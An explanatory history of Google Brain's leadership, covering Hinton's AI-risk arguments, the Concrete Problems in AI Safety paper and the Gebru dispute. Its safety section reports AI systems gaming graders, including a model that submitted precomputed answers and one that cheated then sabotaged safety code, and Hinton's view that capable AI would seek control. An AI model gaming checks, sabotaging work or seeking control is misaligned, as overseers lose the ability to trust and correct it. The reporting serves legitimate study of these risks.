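# The leadership of Google Brain, 2011 to 2023

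## How Google Brain began and who ran it

Google Brain was Google's deep learning research group. Jeff Dean, Andrew Ng and Greg Corrado started it in 2011 inside Google X, the company's laboratory for speculative projects. It lasted until April 2023, when Google merged it with DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014 and run separately. Google Brain's researchers rebuilt Google Translate, released TensorFlow, a widely used software library for building neural networks, and in 2017 published the Transformer, the design behind most large language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next). For most of its life the group belonged to Google Research, the company's research division, which was at times also called Google AI.

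Outsiders could often learn little from the titles of the people who ran Google Brain. Ng led the project as a consultant, and Dean led it for about six years as a Senior Fellow, which is an engineering rank rather than a management post.

### Neural networks, and why few companies wanted them

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its connection, adds up the results, and passes the total to the next layer. Programmers train the network on examples instead of writing rules for the task. They measure how far its output is from the right answer, adjust the strengths slightly to reduce the error, and repeat the process many times. In a network that sorts photographs, the first layer usually learns to respond to edges, later layers to shapes made of edges, and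 the last ones to whole objects such as faces. Deep learning is machine learning that uses networks with many layers.

Neural networks date back to the 1940s, and in 2011 most computer scientists still thought poorly of them. In *The Great A.I. Awakening*, a New York Times Magazine history of the group, Lewis-Kraus (2016) traced much of the distrust to the Perceptron, a network of the late 1950s. The US Navy, which sponsored it, expected it to walk, talk and be conscious, but it did almost none of that. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, and a colleague then proved that a single-layer network could never solve certain very simple problems. Interest returned in the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton and a few others worked out how to correct errors across several layers. It then collapsed again, and Hinton told Lewis-Kraus that "we oversold it."

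The main obstacle was that networks with many layers needed more computing power and data than anyone had. High Scalability's *Jeff Dean on Large-Scale Deep Learning at Google* gives the same reason for the stall of the 1990s. Hinton's camp kept insisting that a really big network would work, but Hinton admitted that this "wasn't a very persuasive argument" while nobody could build one.

Microsoft scientists had presented deep learning work on speech recognition in 2011, as Markoff (2012) pointed out in the New York Times article *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat?* Lewis-Kraus was therefore a little too generous to Google when he described Google Brain as the first major commercial institution to invest in the approach. But Google had enormous data centres, which the founders of Google Brain meant to use.

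### From Project Marvin to Google Brain

Ng was a computer science professor at Stanford. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Andrew Ng* episode, he recalled that one chart gave him the conviction to start. Adam Coates, a member of his Stanford group, had plotted performance against model size, and performance kept improving as models grew. Stanford could offer only a few processors, so Ng and Sebastian Thrun, the roboticist who had set up Google X, pitched the idea to Google. Senior people in the field tried to talk Ng out of it, telling him that serious researchers invented new network designs and that merely making networks bigger was a bad career move.

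Google X funded the work under the name Project Marvin. Lewis-Kraus interpreted the name as a tribute to Marvin Minsky. iNFOnews' *Andrew Ng hates paranoid androids, and other fun facts* suggests it may refer to the depressed robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and credits Ng, who disliked the association, with changing the name to Google Brain. Lewis-Kraus instead writes that the new name caught on among Google's engineers.

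Dean joined by chance. He had worked at Google since 1999 and had helped build the core software behind nearly all of its large products. In early 2011 he ran into Ng in an office kitchen, heard about Project Marvin, and began giving it his "20 percent", the share of working hours that Google expected employees to spend outside their main job. His undergraduate thesis of 1990 dealt with training neural networks on many processors at once, when his department's parallel computer had 32. He told the podcast Latent Space in February 2026 that he had always thought neural networks were the right abstraction and had lacked only the computing power.

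Dean soon suggested bringing in Corrado, a colleague with a background in neuroscience. In the spring they took on Quoc Le, one of Ng's best doctoral students, as the project's first intern. Dean, Ng and Corrado were all still working on it part-time.

Dean probably misremembered when he told Latent Space that he began working on neural networks at Google in "late 2011". Le remembers starting around April, after Dean had joined, and by December Dean had co-authored a paper reporting a finished experiment on 1,000 machines.

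This sequence largely explains why lists of the founders differ. Ng conceived the project and persuaded Google to take it on, and Stanford HAI's *Andrew Ng* profile accordingly lists him as "Founder & Lead". People who count the first working team as founders add Dean and Corrado; Fortune (2016), for instance, introduced Dean as one of the co-founders. Some short summaries name only Ng and Corrado, which is hard to defend, since it was Dean who proposed Corrado. Other lists include Le or Samy Bengio, a researcher who later managed part of the group.

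Le was arguably there at the start, and he led the group's first big experiment, which made it famous, but he arrived as an intern after others had set up the project. The case for Bengio is weaker. He was not one of the eight people who signed the paper on that experiment, though they thanked him for helpful discussions. The best-supported list of founders is Ng, Dean and Corrado, with Ng as the originator.

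### The cat experiment

Le wanted to know whether a network could learn to recognise a kind of object without any labelled examples of it. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues took 10 million 200-by-200-pixel frames from YouTube, one per video, and fed them to an autoencoder, a network that summarises an image internally and then tries to rebuild the image from that summary alone.

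Training reduced the squared difference between the original image and the rebuilt one while penalising activity inside the network, so that only a few units would respond strongly to any given picture. This pressure tends to make units specialise. The network had nine layers and a billion adjustable connections, when other large networks in the literature had around 10 million.

A network of that size would not fit on one computer. Dean specialised in spreading a single program across thousands of machines, and the team built a software system to do this, DistBelief, which Google later reworked into TensorFlow. DistBelief split each copy of the network across 169 machines and trained five copies at the same time, each on a different fifth of the images. Each copy fetched the current connection strengths from central servers, calculated corrections from a batch of 100 images, and sent them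 back without waiting for the other four, so a slow machine delayed only its own copy. The training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

Le and colleagues then looked for single units that acted as detectors, using 37,000 test images, 13,026 of them faces. The best unit told faces from other things with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 74% for the best of 100,000 simple filters and 64.8% for answering "not a face" every time. When the team removed images with detectable faces from the training set and trained again, the best score fell to 72.5%, so the network had learned to detect faces from the videos.

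Another unit responded to cat faces, with a modest accuracy of about 75% on a similar test. The result became famous for a blurry picture of a cat, which the researchers produced by computing which image would activate the unit most.

The team also tested the network on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using a version with about 14 million images in roughly 22,000 categories. This time they used labels to train the network further, starting from the features it had already learned. It chose the right category 15.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the previous best result and less than 0.005% for random guessing.

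Le and colleagues also trained the same network on the labelled photographs alone, with no unlabelled stage beforehand, and it reached 13.6%, a result that most retellings leave out. So about two thirds of the improvement over the old record came without the unlabelled images that gave the experiment its name. On an older ImageNet set with about 10,000 categories, the network beat the previous best of 16.7% only with the unlabelled stage, scoring 19.2% with it and 16.1% without it.

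Ng later drew a similar lesson, saying on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the early team had been right about scale but had put too much effort, for the time, into learning without labels.

Popular accounts got some of these details wrong. Markoff wrote that the network had roughly doubled earlier accuracy, but the gain was 70%. X's *Brain* page describes the training data as images of cats taken from YouTube videos. This error matters because the team picked frames at random, without looking for cats.

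### What the group won inside Google

The project had already left Google X when the public heard about the cat in June 2012. Google scientists told Markoff that the project was now in the division that housed the search business. X dates the move to "late 2012", perhaps because the formal transfer came after the staff had moved, but Markoff's June newspaper report is strong evidence that the work had moved by then.

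This also means that the group earned its move through its early results rather than press attention. Lewis-Kraus reported that the speech recognition team replaced part of its old system with a neural network and got the biggest improvement in quality anyone had seen in 20 years. The head of Google X once said that Brain had paid for the entire cost of X. The group still had fewer than ten people when it moved.

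Fame helped the team spread its work within Google. When Dean and Ng announced the cat result in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I* (2012), they wrote that they were already working with other Google groups on speech and language. For a while the team shared a floor with the company's executives, until an administrator asked the team to stop letting people sleep on the couch outside the founders' suite. Dean (2015) reported in *Building More Intelligent Computer Systems with Large-Scale Deep Learning* that by early 2015 dozens of Google groups were training models with Brain's software, for uses including translation and predicting clicks on advertisements. Fortune reported over 1,000 deep learning projects by late 2016.

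The group's needs began to shape Google's hardware spending. Dean calculated that if everyone talked to their Android phone for three minutes a day, Google would have to double or triple its number of computers. He presented this to the executives in two slides. The alternative was the tensor processing unit, a cheaper, less precise chip made for neural networks. Dean recalled in Sequoia Capital's *LIVE* (2025), an on-stage interview, that he had helped start that programme in 2013.

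### The chain of command

Ng was in charge in the first year, though he was not a regular Google employee. Google listed him as "visiting faculty" in the 2012 announcement, and Markoff named him and Dean as joint leaders of the research. Ng left in the group's second year, around the time Hinton arrived. His online machine learning course had drawn 100,000 students in 2011, and a year later he co-founded the teaching company Coursera, according to *AI Visionary Teaches Humans to Teach Computers* in Manufacturing Business Technology. He later ran AI research at the Chinese company Baidu.

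Dean took over in 2012, though his official position barely reflected it. In August 2013 his old university department, UW CSE (2013), shared an interview that still linked him with Google's Systems Infrastructure Group. In February 2015 a lecture programme listed him as a Senior Fellow in Google's "Knowledge Group". Lewis-Kraus, who spent months at Brain's offices in 2016, called him the "de facto head". Senior Fellow was the top rank on Google's technical ladder, and as late as 2018 only Dean and his long-time programming partner Sanjay Ghemawat held it.

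The overhaul of Google Translate best shows what Dean could do in this position. In autumn 2015 he assigned two engineers to Mike Schuster, a Brain researcher who was trying to turn Le's experimental translation network into a product. In February 2016 Dean and Corrado approached Macduff Hughes, the director of Translate, at lunch during a company retreat and proposed replacing ten years of his engineers' code with a neural network.

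Hughes guessed that the new translation system might take three years, but Dean thought they could finish it by the end of the year. Although Hughes did not believe him, he told his staff to prepare because he was not going to be "the one to say Jeff Dean can't deliver speed". Google launched the system that September, and in November extended it to translation between English and eight other languages. Dean ran a research group rather than Hughes's product, and he got his way mostly through his reputation.

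He had less control over Brain itself, which by then had about a hundred members. According to Google Research's *Google Brain Team* page, members "set their own research agenda". Most of them worked in Mountain View, with smaller groups in Cambridge (Massachusetts), London, Montreal, New York, San Francisco, Toronto and Zurich. Google also spread computing power among researchers. A Latent Space host told Dean that a former OpenAI executive who had moved to Google had criticized this approach, saying that OpenAI would stake everything on one project while everyone at Google had a quota. Dean said he would "somewhat agree". A head of Brain could find people and machines for a project he believed in, as the Translate work showed, but the group was not set up to drop everything else for it.

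John Giannandrea, the executive in charge of both search and AI, ranked above Dean. When Giannandrea left for Apple in April 2018, Google split the two areas and gave AI to Dean. TWIML AI's *Systems and Software for Machine Learning at Scale with Jeff Dean* (2018), a podcast episode dated 2 April, the day the news came out, still introduced him as head of Google Brain. The promotion put him formally in charge of the division around Brain as well, and added a layer of managers between him and the researchers he had once recruited one at a time.

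Megan Kacholia was a vice president of Google Brain. Samy Bengio managed researchers, including Timnit Gebru, who co-led the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and former chief scientist of Uber, joined Google in 2020 and took over Bengio's responsibilities when Bengio resigned in April 2021.

Google Research's *Zoubin Ghahramani* profile gives his title as vice president of research, "leading Google Brain". It mentions an award from 2021, so it was written that year or later. Ghahramani ran Brain, while Dean led the whole division, but some lists from 2021 name both men and Hinton as the group's leaders without distinguishing their roles.

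| Person | Part in running Google Brain | Dates | Formal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng | Started the project and led it, later jointly with Dean | 2011–2012 | Consultant, visiting faculty |
| Jeff Dean | Joint leader, then head in practice | 2011–April 2018 | Senior Fellow |
| John Giannandrea | Executive above Dean | Until April 2018 | Head of search and AI |
| Jeff Dean | Head of the division that contained Brain | April 2018–April 2023 | Head of Google's AI work |
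| Megan Kacholia | Senior manager | In post in 2020 | Vice president |
| Samy Bengio | Manager of researchers | Until April 2021 | Research manager |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Bengio's successor, then head of Brain | Joined 2020, took over from Bengio in April 2021 | Vice president of research |

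## Geoffrey Hinton at Google, and what Hinton and Jeff Dean have said about AI risk

### The 64-year-old intern

Geoffrey Hinton first worked at Google in the summer of 2012, as an intern supervised by Dean. He was a professor at the University of Toronto and had worked in AI since the early 1970s, but Google had no better category for a professor who would stay only a few months. The investor Jacobs (2025) introduced the story with the phrase "64-year-old intern" in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*, an on-stage interview with both men at the 2025 NeurIPS conference.

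That autumn Hinton and two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, published a network, now known as AlexNet, that won that year's ImageNet contest for recognising photographs. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky had trained it on two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, a written summary of the 2025 conversation.

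Google already had a deep learning group, but AlexNet's results showed why it might also want these three people. A version of AlexNet scored 32.6% on the older ImageNet set where the cat network had scored 19.2%. The two teams may have divided the photographs differently for testing, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

### The DNNresearch auction

Days after the paper came out, Kai Yu, a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu, emailed Hinton. A Baidu vice president then offered Hinton and the students $12 million for a few years' work. The fullest account of what happened next is Metz's *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (2021), a Wired article adapted from his book.

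Hinton asked Baidu whether he could look for other offers first, and Baidu agreed. He and his students realised that technology companies would pay far more to buy a business than to hire three academics, so they set up DNNresearch, which had three employees, no products and no plans to make any. According to TeamDay's summary, Hinton said on stage in 2025 that acquisition money was about ten times bigger than salary money. A Toronto lawyer told him he could either hire a professional negotiator, who might anger the buyers, or hold an auction.

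The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, which was then two years old and almost unknown. Hinton ran the auction by email in December 2012 from room 731 of Harrah's, a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe, during the NeurIPS conference. He did not tell the bidders who their rivals were. Each bid had to raise the price by at least $1 million, and the auction ended if nobody bid again within an hour of the time stamp on the last bid's email. Microsoft complained beforehand that the bids would go through Gmail, where Google might read them.

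DeepMind offered shares instead of cash and soon dropped out. Microsoft dropped out, returned, and left for good at about $22 million. Baidu and Google kept bidding, usually waiting until the last minute or two of each countdown, and Hinton eventually cut the countdown from an hour to 30 minutes. Close to midnight, with the price at $44 million, he suspended the bidding so that he could sleep. The next day he announced that the auction was over and that he had chosen Google.

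The bidders at Google thought he was joking, since the price was still rising. But Hinton cared more about finding the right place for his research than about getting the highest price, and his students felt much the same. He later admitted to Metz that he had wanted Google to win all along. A back injury kept him from sitting down, and therefore from taking commercial flights, so working for a company in Beijing was never very practical. Baidu's bids probably raised the price without much affecting who won.

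Hinton also knew Dean from the summer. On Hinton's 65th birthday, during the week of the auction, Dean and Alan Eustace, Google's head of engineering, had dinner with Hinton and his two students. They mainly wanted to assess the students, whom they had never met.

### What Hinton did at Google

Google completed the purchase in March 2013, and Hinton then worked part-time at both Google and the university. He wrote in his announcement that Google would let him "see what we can do with very large-scale computation". He later held the title of vice president and engineering fellow and led a small research group in Toronto, but his influence came mainly from his ideas and the people he brought with him.

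Sutskever stayed for less than three years. In 2014 he, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le published the translation network that Google later built on when it overhauled Google Translate. He left at the end of 2015 to co-found OpenAI, where he was chief scientist until 2024, and then co-founded another laboratory, Safe Superintelligence. Krizhevsky left Google in 2017.

The best example of Hinton's own work at Google is *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which he wrote with Vinyals and Dean. Researchers can usually improve accuracy by training several networks and averaging their answers, but running all of them for every user takes too much computation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean wanted to transfer what a large network, or a group of them, had learned into one small network.

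Their method uses the probabilities that the large network gives to wrong answers. A good network shown a photograph of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratio between the two carries information about what cars look like that the label "car" lacks. The small network can learn from this ratio only if the probabilities are large enough to affect its training.

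A network first produces a score *z* for each category and then converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton and his co-authors divided every score by a number *T*, the temperature, before the conversion:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose the scores are 10 for car, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At the usual temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At a temperature of 5, they become about 70%, 21% and 9%. The small network trains at the raised temperature to match these softer probabilities, then uses a temperature of 1 after training.

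In a test on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it learned from the probabilities that the large one gave each digit. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probability of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

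They also tried the method on a speech recognition system of the kind Google used in Android phones. Averaging the predictions of ten networks raised accuracy on short slices of sound from 58.9% to 61.1%, and a single distilled network reached 60.8%.

Rich Caruana and colleagues at Cornell had used the basic idea before Hinton, compressing groups of models into single networks in 2006, and the 2015 paper credits them. Hinton and his co-authors developed a more general method and, with Google's resources, tested it at a scale that few universities could have afforded. The main NeurIPS conference rejected the paper in 2014, but distillation is now a standard way to make cheaper versions of large models, including Google's Gemini.

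Google also made use of another of Hinton's older ideas, the mixture of experts, in which a network contains many specialised parts and uses only a few for each input. Hinton had helped develop the approach in 1991, and in 2017 he and Dean helped write a Google Brain paper that applied it to very large language networks. By August 2026 Dean was saying that the approach had made training nearly ten times as efficient and that most leading models used it, according to 虎嗅网's *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026), a Chinese report of a talk at Stanford.

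Hinton had little to do with some of the group's most important decisions. He said in 2025 that he had not fully grasped that bigger networks work better until 2014, three years after Ng had used that idea to win Google's support for the project. He also said that he had not paid nearly enough attention to the Transformer at first, because he was more interested in mechanisms that a brain might use. These remarks come from TeamDay, a weak source for his exact words, but both fit his published work from those years.

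### Why Hinton changed his mind

Hinton's interest in the brain also led him to change his mind about AI risk. For most of his career he had assumed that making artificial networks more like brains would make them better. In his last years at Google he looked for ways to run networks on low-power analogue hardware that would work more like a brain. By early 2023 he had concluded that digital computers had an advantage brains could never match. He set out the argument in interviews and lectures that spring.

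1. A digital network's knowledge lies in its connection strengths, so any suitable computer can run an exact copy.
2. Thousands of copies can therefore study different data at the same time and then pool the changes to their connections. Each copy gains from what all the others have learned. Hinton told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people all knew something as soon as one of them had learned it.
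3. People cannot do this. Every brain is wired differently, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head. A teacher has to produce sentences, and the student has to work out how to change their own brain so as to produce similar ones. This is a form of distillation, and it is slow: a sentence carries perhaps a few hundred bits of information, while two copies of a large network can exchange billions of numbers.
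4. Large language models had at most about a trillion connections, compared with roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, yet GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, knew hundreds of times more than any one person. Hinton inferred that the method used to train these networks might be better than whatever the brain uses.
5. Machines might therefore overtake people much sooner than he had thought. He had expected it to take 30 to 50 years or longer. In May 2023 he changed this to 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

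The second step is hard to dispute, because Google Brain had trained the cat network this way in 2011. The fourth step is weaker. GPT-4 had read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime, so its wide knowledge might reflect the amount of data rather than a better way of learning. People also seem to need far fewer examples. Hinton replied that this comparison was unfair because it matched an adult with years of experience against an untrained network, and that trained large language models could also learn new tasks from a few examples.

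Even if all five steps are right, they show only that machines may become more capable than people. Hinton argued that such machines would be dangerous because people would misuse them, and because a system able to set its own intermediate goals would probably seek more control, which helps with almost any goal.

### The resignation and Dean's reply

Hinton told Google in April 2023 that he was resigning. The New York Times published the news on 1 May, days after Google announced the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind. He told the newspaper that part of him regretted his life's work and he consoled himself with the usual excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

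The same day, Hinton objected on Twitter to what he saw as the article's implication that he had left to criticise Google. He wrote that he had left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI" without considering how this affected the company, and added that "Google has acted very responsibly." He also told MIT Technology Review that at 75 he was getting too old for detailed technical work.

In the Times interview, Hinton said that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year. He said that competition with Microsoft was now pushing both companies to release products in a race that might be impossible to stop.

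In a short public reply, Dean thanked Hinton for a decade of contributions and said he would miss him. He wrote that Google remained committed to "a responsible approach to AI" and was "continually learning to understand emerging risks while also innovating boldly". He did not address Hinton's argument about digital networks or say how soon he thought machines might overtake people.

### Dean and Hinton on the risks since then

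Dean has been most specific about how people and governments might use AI. In July 2018, three months after taking charge of Google's AI work, he signed a pledge not to help develop or use lethal autonomous weapons. It was organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with catastrophic risks. In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, he wrote that mass surveillance violated the US Constitution and discouraged free expression. The following month he and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

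Dean discussed the loss of human control over AI in early 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. He placed himself between people who expected AI to overwhelm humanity and people who saw nothing to worry about, and he thought both groups were too passive. He said people should steer AI towards uses such as education and health care, and use policy and technical safeguards to keep computers from taking over. He regarded this as an engineering problem and pointed to aircraft software, which engineers have learned to make very reliable despite the danger of the task.

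Hinton is much less confident that anyone knows how to solve it. At a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was closer than he had ever believed, and that nobody knew how to make sure it stayed under control. He compared human supervision to "asking a five-year-old child to supervise an extremely tough adult" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). This is a problem for the aircraft analogy, because the engineers who check flight software understand what it is supposed to do. The three-year forecast in the article's headline came from the other speaker, the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano.

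Hinton had spent much of that autumn campaigning. In October he and 400 other scientists called for a global body to contain AI (Constantin 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). In early November he told the Guardian that people might turn out to have been better off without the technology, and that it could cause a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems (Booth 2026, *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton*). He also briefed European leaders at the EU's first AI summit (Stanciuc 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*).

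When asked that month whether AI might exterminate humanity, Hinton answered, "I think there is a significant chance of that." He thought people could still do a lot to prevent it but were not putting in nearly enough effort. Kennedy (2026), who interviewed him for *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, placed him firmly among those who want to slow AI development. He was not convinced by the argument that safety-minded companies should press on in case China gets there first.

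The two men remain friends, and their clearest recorded disagreement is about how hard the control problem is. They have also chosen different work. Hinton told Kennedy that AI was close to being able to develop its own successors without human help, and she reported that he did not want anyone to take that step without adequate regulation and safety systems. Dean left Google in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate the whole scientific research cycle. 虎嗅网 reported that he had registered it as a public benefit corporation and wanted to share the results. He presented it as a way to speed up science and engineering in general, not as a reply to Hinton.

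## Safety research and the Ethical AI dispute

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In June 2016, Google Brain researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman of OpenAI. The paper, about how to control AI systems, appeared nearly seven years before Hinton resigned to warn about the same problem.

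The paper deals with accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Much of the public discussion was about superintelligent machines, and Amodei and colleagues thought this led to speculation without much precision. They chose five problems that researchers could study on existing systems, and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
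- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but people cannot check every decision it makes.
- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned its habits in an office, and some of them are dangerous in a factory.

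The obvious remedies often fail. A designer could penalise the robot for breaking vases, but could never list everything else it might damage. If the designer penalised every change to the room, the robot would try to stop other people from changing anything. It is better to penalise differences from how the room would look if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is also dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

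Both lead authors soon left Google for OpenAI, Amodei in 2016 and Olah in 2018. In 2021 they helped found Anthropic, now one of Google's main competitors.

Of the five problems, reward hacking is the one researchers have most clearly documented in recent leading models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to write a faster program, found the answer the grading software had already computed and submitted it. In November 2025 Anthropic described an experimental model that learned to cheat on coding exercises and then, without being trained to, sabotaged code for safety research. That result also involves distributional shift, because the misbehavior spread to a new setting.

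### The Ethical AI team

Amodei and his co-authors left bias and fairness to other researchers, though they wrote that they strongly supported such work. At Google, Margaret Mitchell did much of it. She arrived from Microsoft in 2016 and formed a small ethical AI team in late 2017. The fullest account of the team is *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a Wired article based partly on interviews with people inside the company.

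Google's internal review of research papers was already slower for this kind of work. Managers had spent months debating whether to release the company's first paper on fairness in machine learning. Mitchell's first paper at Google, on detecting smiles equally well on different faces, required several rounds of meetings with lawyers.

Timnit Gebru became co-leader in September 2018. She and Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, had recently shown that commercial programs for guessing gender from a photograph were nearly perfect for white men and highly inaccurate for Black women. Dean and Samy Bengio had met Gebru at a workshop for Black researchers in 2017 and suggested there that she consider joining Google Brain.

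Gebru and Mitchell both reported to Bengio, and by 2020 he reported to Megan Kacholia. The Ethical AI team had about a dozen members, including sociologists and anthropologists, and had more freedom than Google's other groups working on responsible AI.

The Ethical AI team had some influence on products. Its members persuaded Gmail's engineers to stop the suggested-reply feature from assuming that an engineer was "he". They also helped convince Google to limit a face recognition service to public figures and offer it only to vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold much broader services. But Google did not regularly assign engineers to this work, and Mitchell sometimes wrote the code for product teams herself.

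Dean's early dealings with Gebru and Mitchell were mixed. Two months after Gebru arrived, she wrote to an internal email list, Brain Women and Allies, about "toxic men" and the shortage of senior women. Dean and a human resources representative called her to a meeting. She and Mitchell later complained to him about their pay, rank and performance reviews. He looked into the complaints, Gebru was promoted, and he let Mitchell change supervisors. He told Gebru that the hiring committee had not seen her whole résumé, which she found hard to believe.

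### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In September 2020, Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models without inviting anyone from their team. That month, Gebru contacted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they agreed to write a paper on the risks. They called it "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", comparing a language model to a parrot that repeats words without knowing what they imply.

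The paper reviewed existing research and reported no new experiments. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft described four main risks.

1. Training uses a great deal of electricity and money. The benefits go mostly to rich organisations, while climate change does most harm to poor communities.
2. Developers collect so much text from the internet that nobody can check it for racist or sexist language. Such collections also overrepresent countries and groups that write a lot online, and may miss recent changes in how people talk about race and sex.
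3. Companies keep investing in models that manipulate language well, which draws effort away from systems that might understand it, or that could learn from smaller and better-chosen data.
4. Fluent text makes people trust a machine too much. The draft gave the example of a Palestinian man whose post saying "good morning" Facebook translated as "attack them", which led to his arrest.

The second argument is probably the strongest, because it depends only on the size of the data. The third has held up least well, since most of the progress in AI after 2020 came from the models that Gebru and Bender wanted researchers to spend less effort on.

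One of the draft's energy figures was also weak. It was a 2019 estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for an unusual kind of training, in which a computer also searches for the best network design. In 2021 Dean and several colleagues recalculated the figure for the search that Google had actually run and got about 3 tonnes. They published this after the dispute, so Gebru could not have cited it.

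Dean knew about the paper early. In October 2020 he wrote in Gebru's annual review that she should help other teams make language software "consistent with our AI Principles". She told him about the draft, and he replied that he would "definitely learn from reading it".

### The order to withdraw it

About a week before Thanksgiving, Kacholia called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to withdraw the paper, which had already been submitted to a conference, or remove her own name and those of her Google colleagues. The deadline was 27 November, the day after the holiday.

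Kacholia gave Bengio a document listing the objections and told him to read it to Gebru without sending it to her, which he did on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's memory and notes, one objection was that the paper treated its topics "casually" and another was that it was too bleak. The document contained no specific edits. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper, and on Monday 30 November Kacholia asked her again to confirm that she would comply.

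On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, she told Kacholia that she would take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave once she had had time to prepare her team. In the other, to Brain Women and Allies, she accused Google of silencing marginalised people and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody held the company's leaders to account.

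The next evening, while Gebru was on holiday in Texas, Kacholia replied that Google would not meet the conditions and was ending Gebru's employment immediately.

### Resignation or firing?

Google has always maintained that it accepted Gebru's resignation, while Gebru said that Google fired her. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains the full text of Gebru's message to the email list and of the explanation Dean sent to staff on 3 December. Gebru's email setting out her conditions is not public, but both sides describe it similarly.

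Dean wrote that Gebru had said she would leave and "work on an end date" if Google refused her demands. Gebru gave much the same account, but she had not named a date. Business Insider's *One of Google's leading AI researchers says she's been fired in retaliation* quotes her as saying that she "hadn't resigned" and had planned to respond after her holiday.

Kacholia's reply is the best evidence against Google's account. She wrote that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects", and gave as a reason that parts of Gebru's message to the email list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". An employer that is only accepting a resignation has no need to bring the date forward because of the employee's conduct. "Firing" is the more accurate word because Gebru had offered to leave later under certain conditions, and Google dismissed her immediately,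 partly for something else she had written.

Dean also defended the decision to block the paper, which he said he and Kacholia had made together. He complained first that the authors had submitted the draft for review one day before the conference deadline, when Google required two weeks. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it, had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers, and had waited two months for the staff's comments. Both accounts could be true, since she could have told the staff early and still submitted the finished draft late. But Dean also acknowledged in his email that someone at Google had approved the paper for submission.

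His other complaint was that the paper "ignored too much relevant research" on making models more efficient and less biased. The draft had 128 references and mentioned some of this work, but argued that these efforts were not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper.

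Even if Dean was right about the missing research, the usual remedy would have been to ask for more citations. Gebru asked what she could change and got no answer. The complaint that the paper painted a bleak picture fits her claim that managers disliked its conclusions, although she has given the only public account of the document containing that complaint. Simonite could not establish who had first objected to the paper or why. Google told him that managers had withheld details because they feared Gebru would spread them around the company.

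Gebru also blamed racism and sexism. The emails show that she had complained about both for years and that her complaints had made her unpopular with some managers, but not how much this affected the decision.

Dean was unfair to her on one smaller point. He told staff that she had urged them to stop work on "critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion). She had told them to stop writing documents, but she had also suggested that they instead hold leaders accountable and seek outside pressure, for example from Congress.

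### The protests and Mitchell's firing

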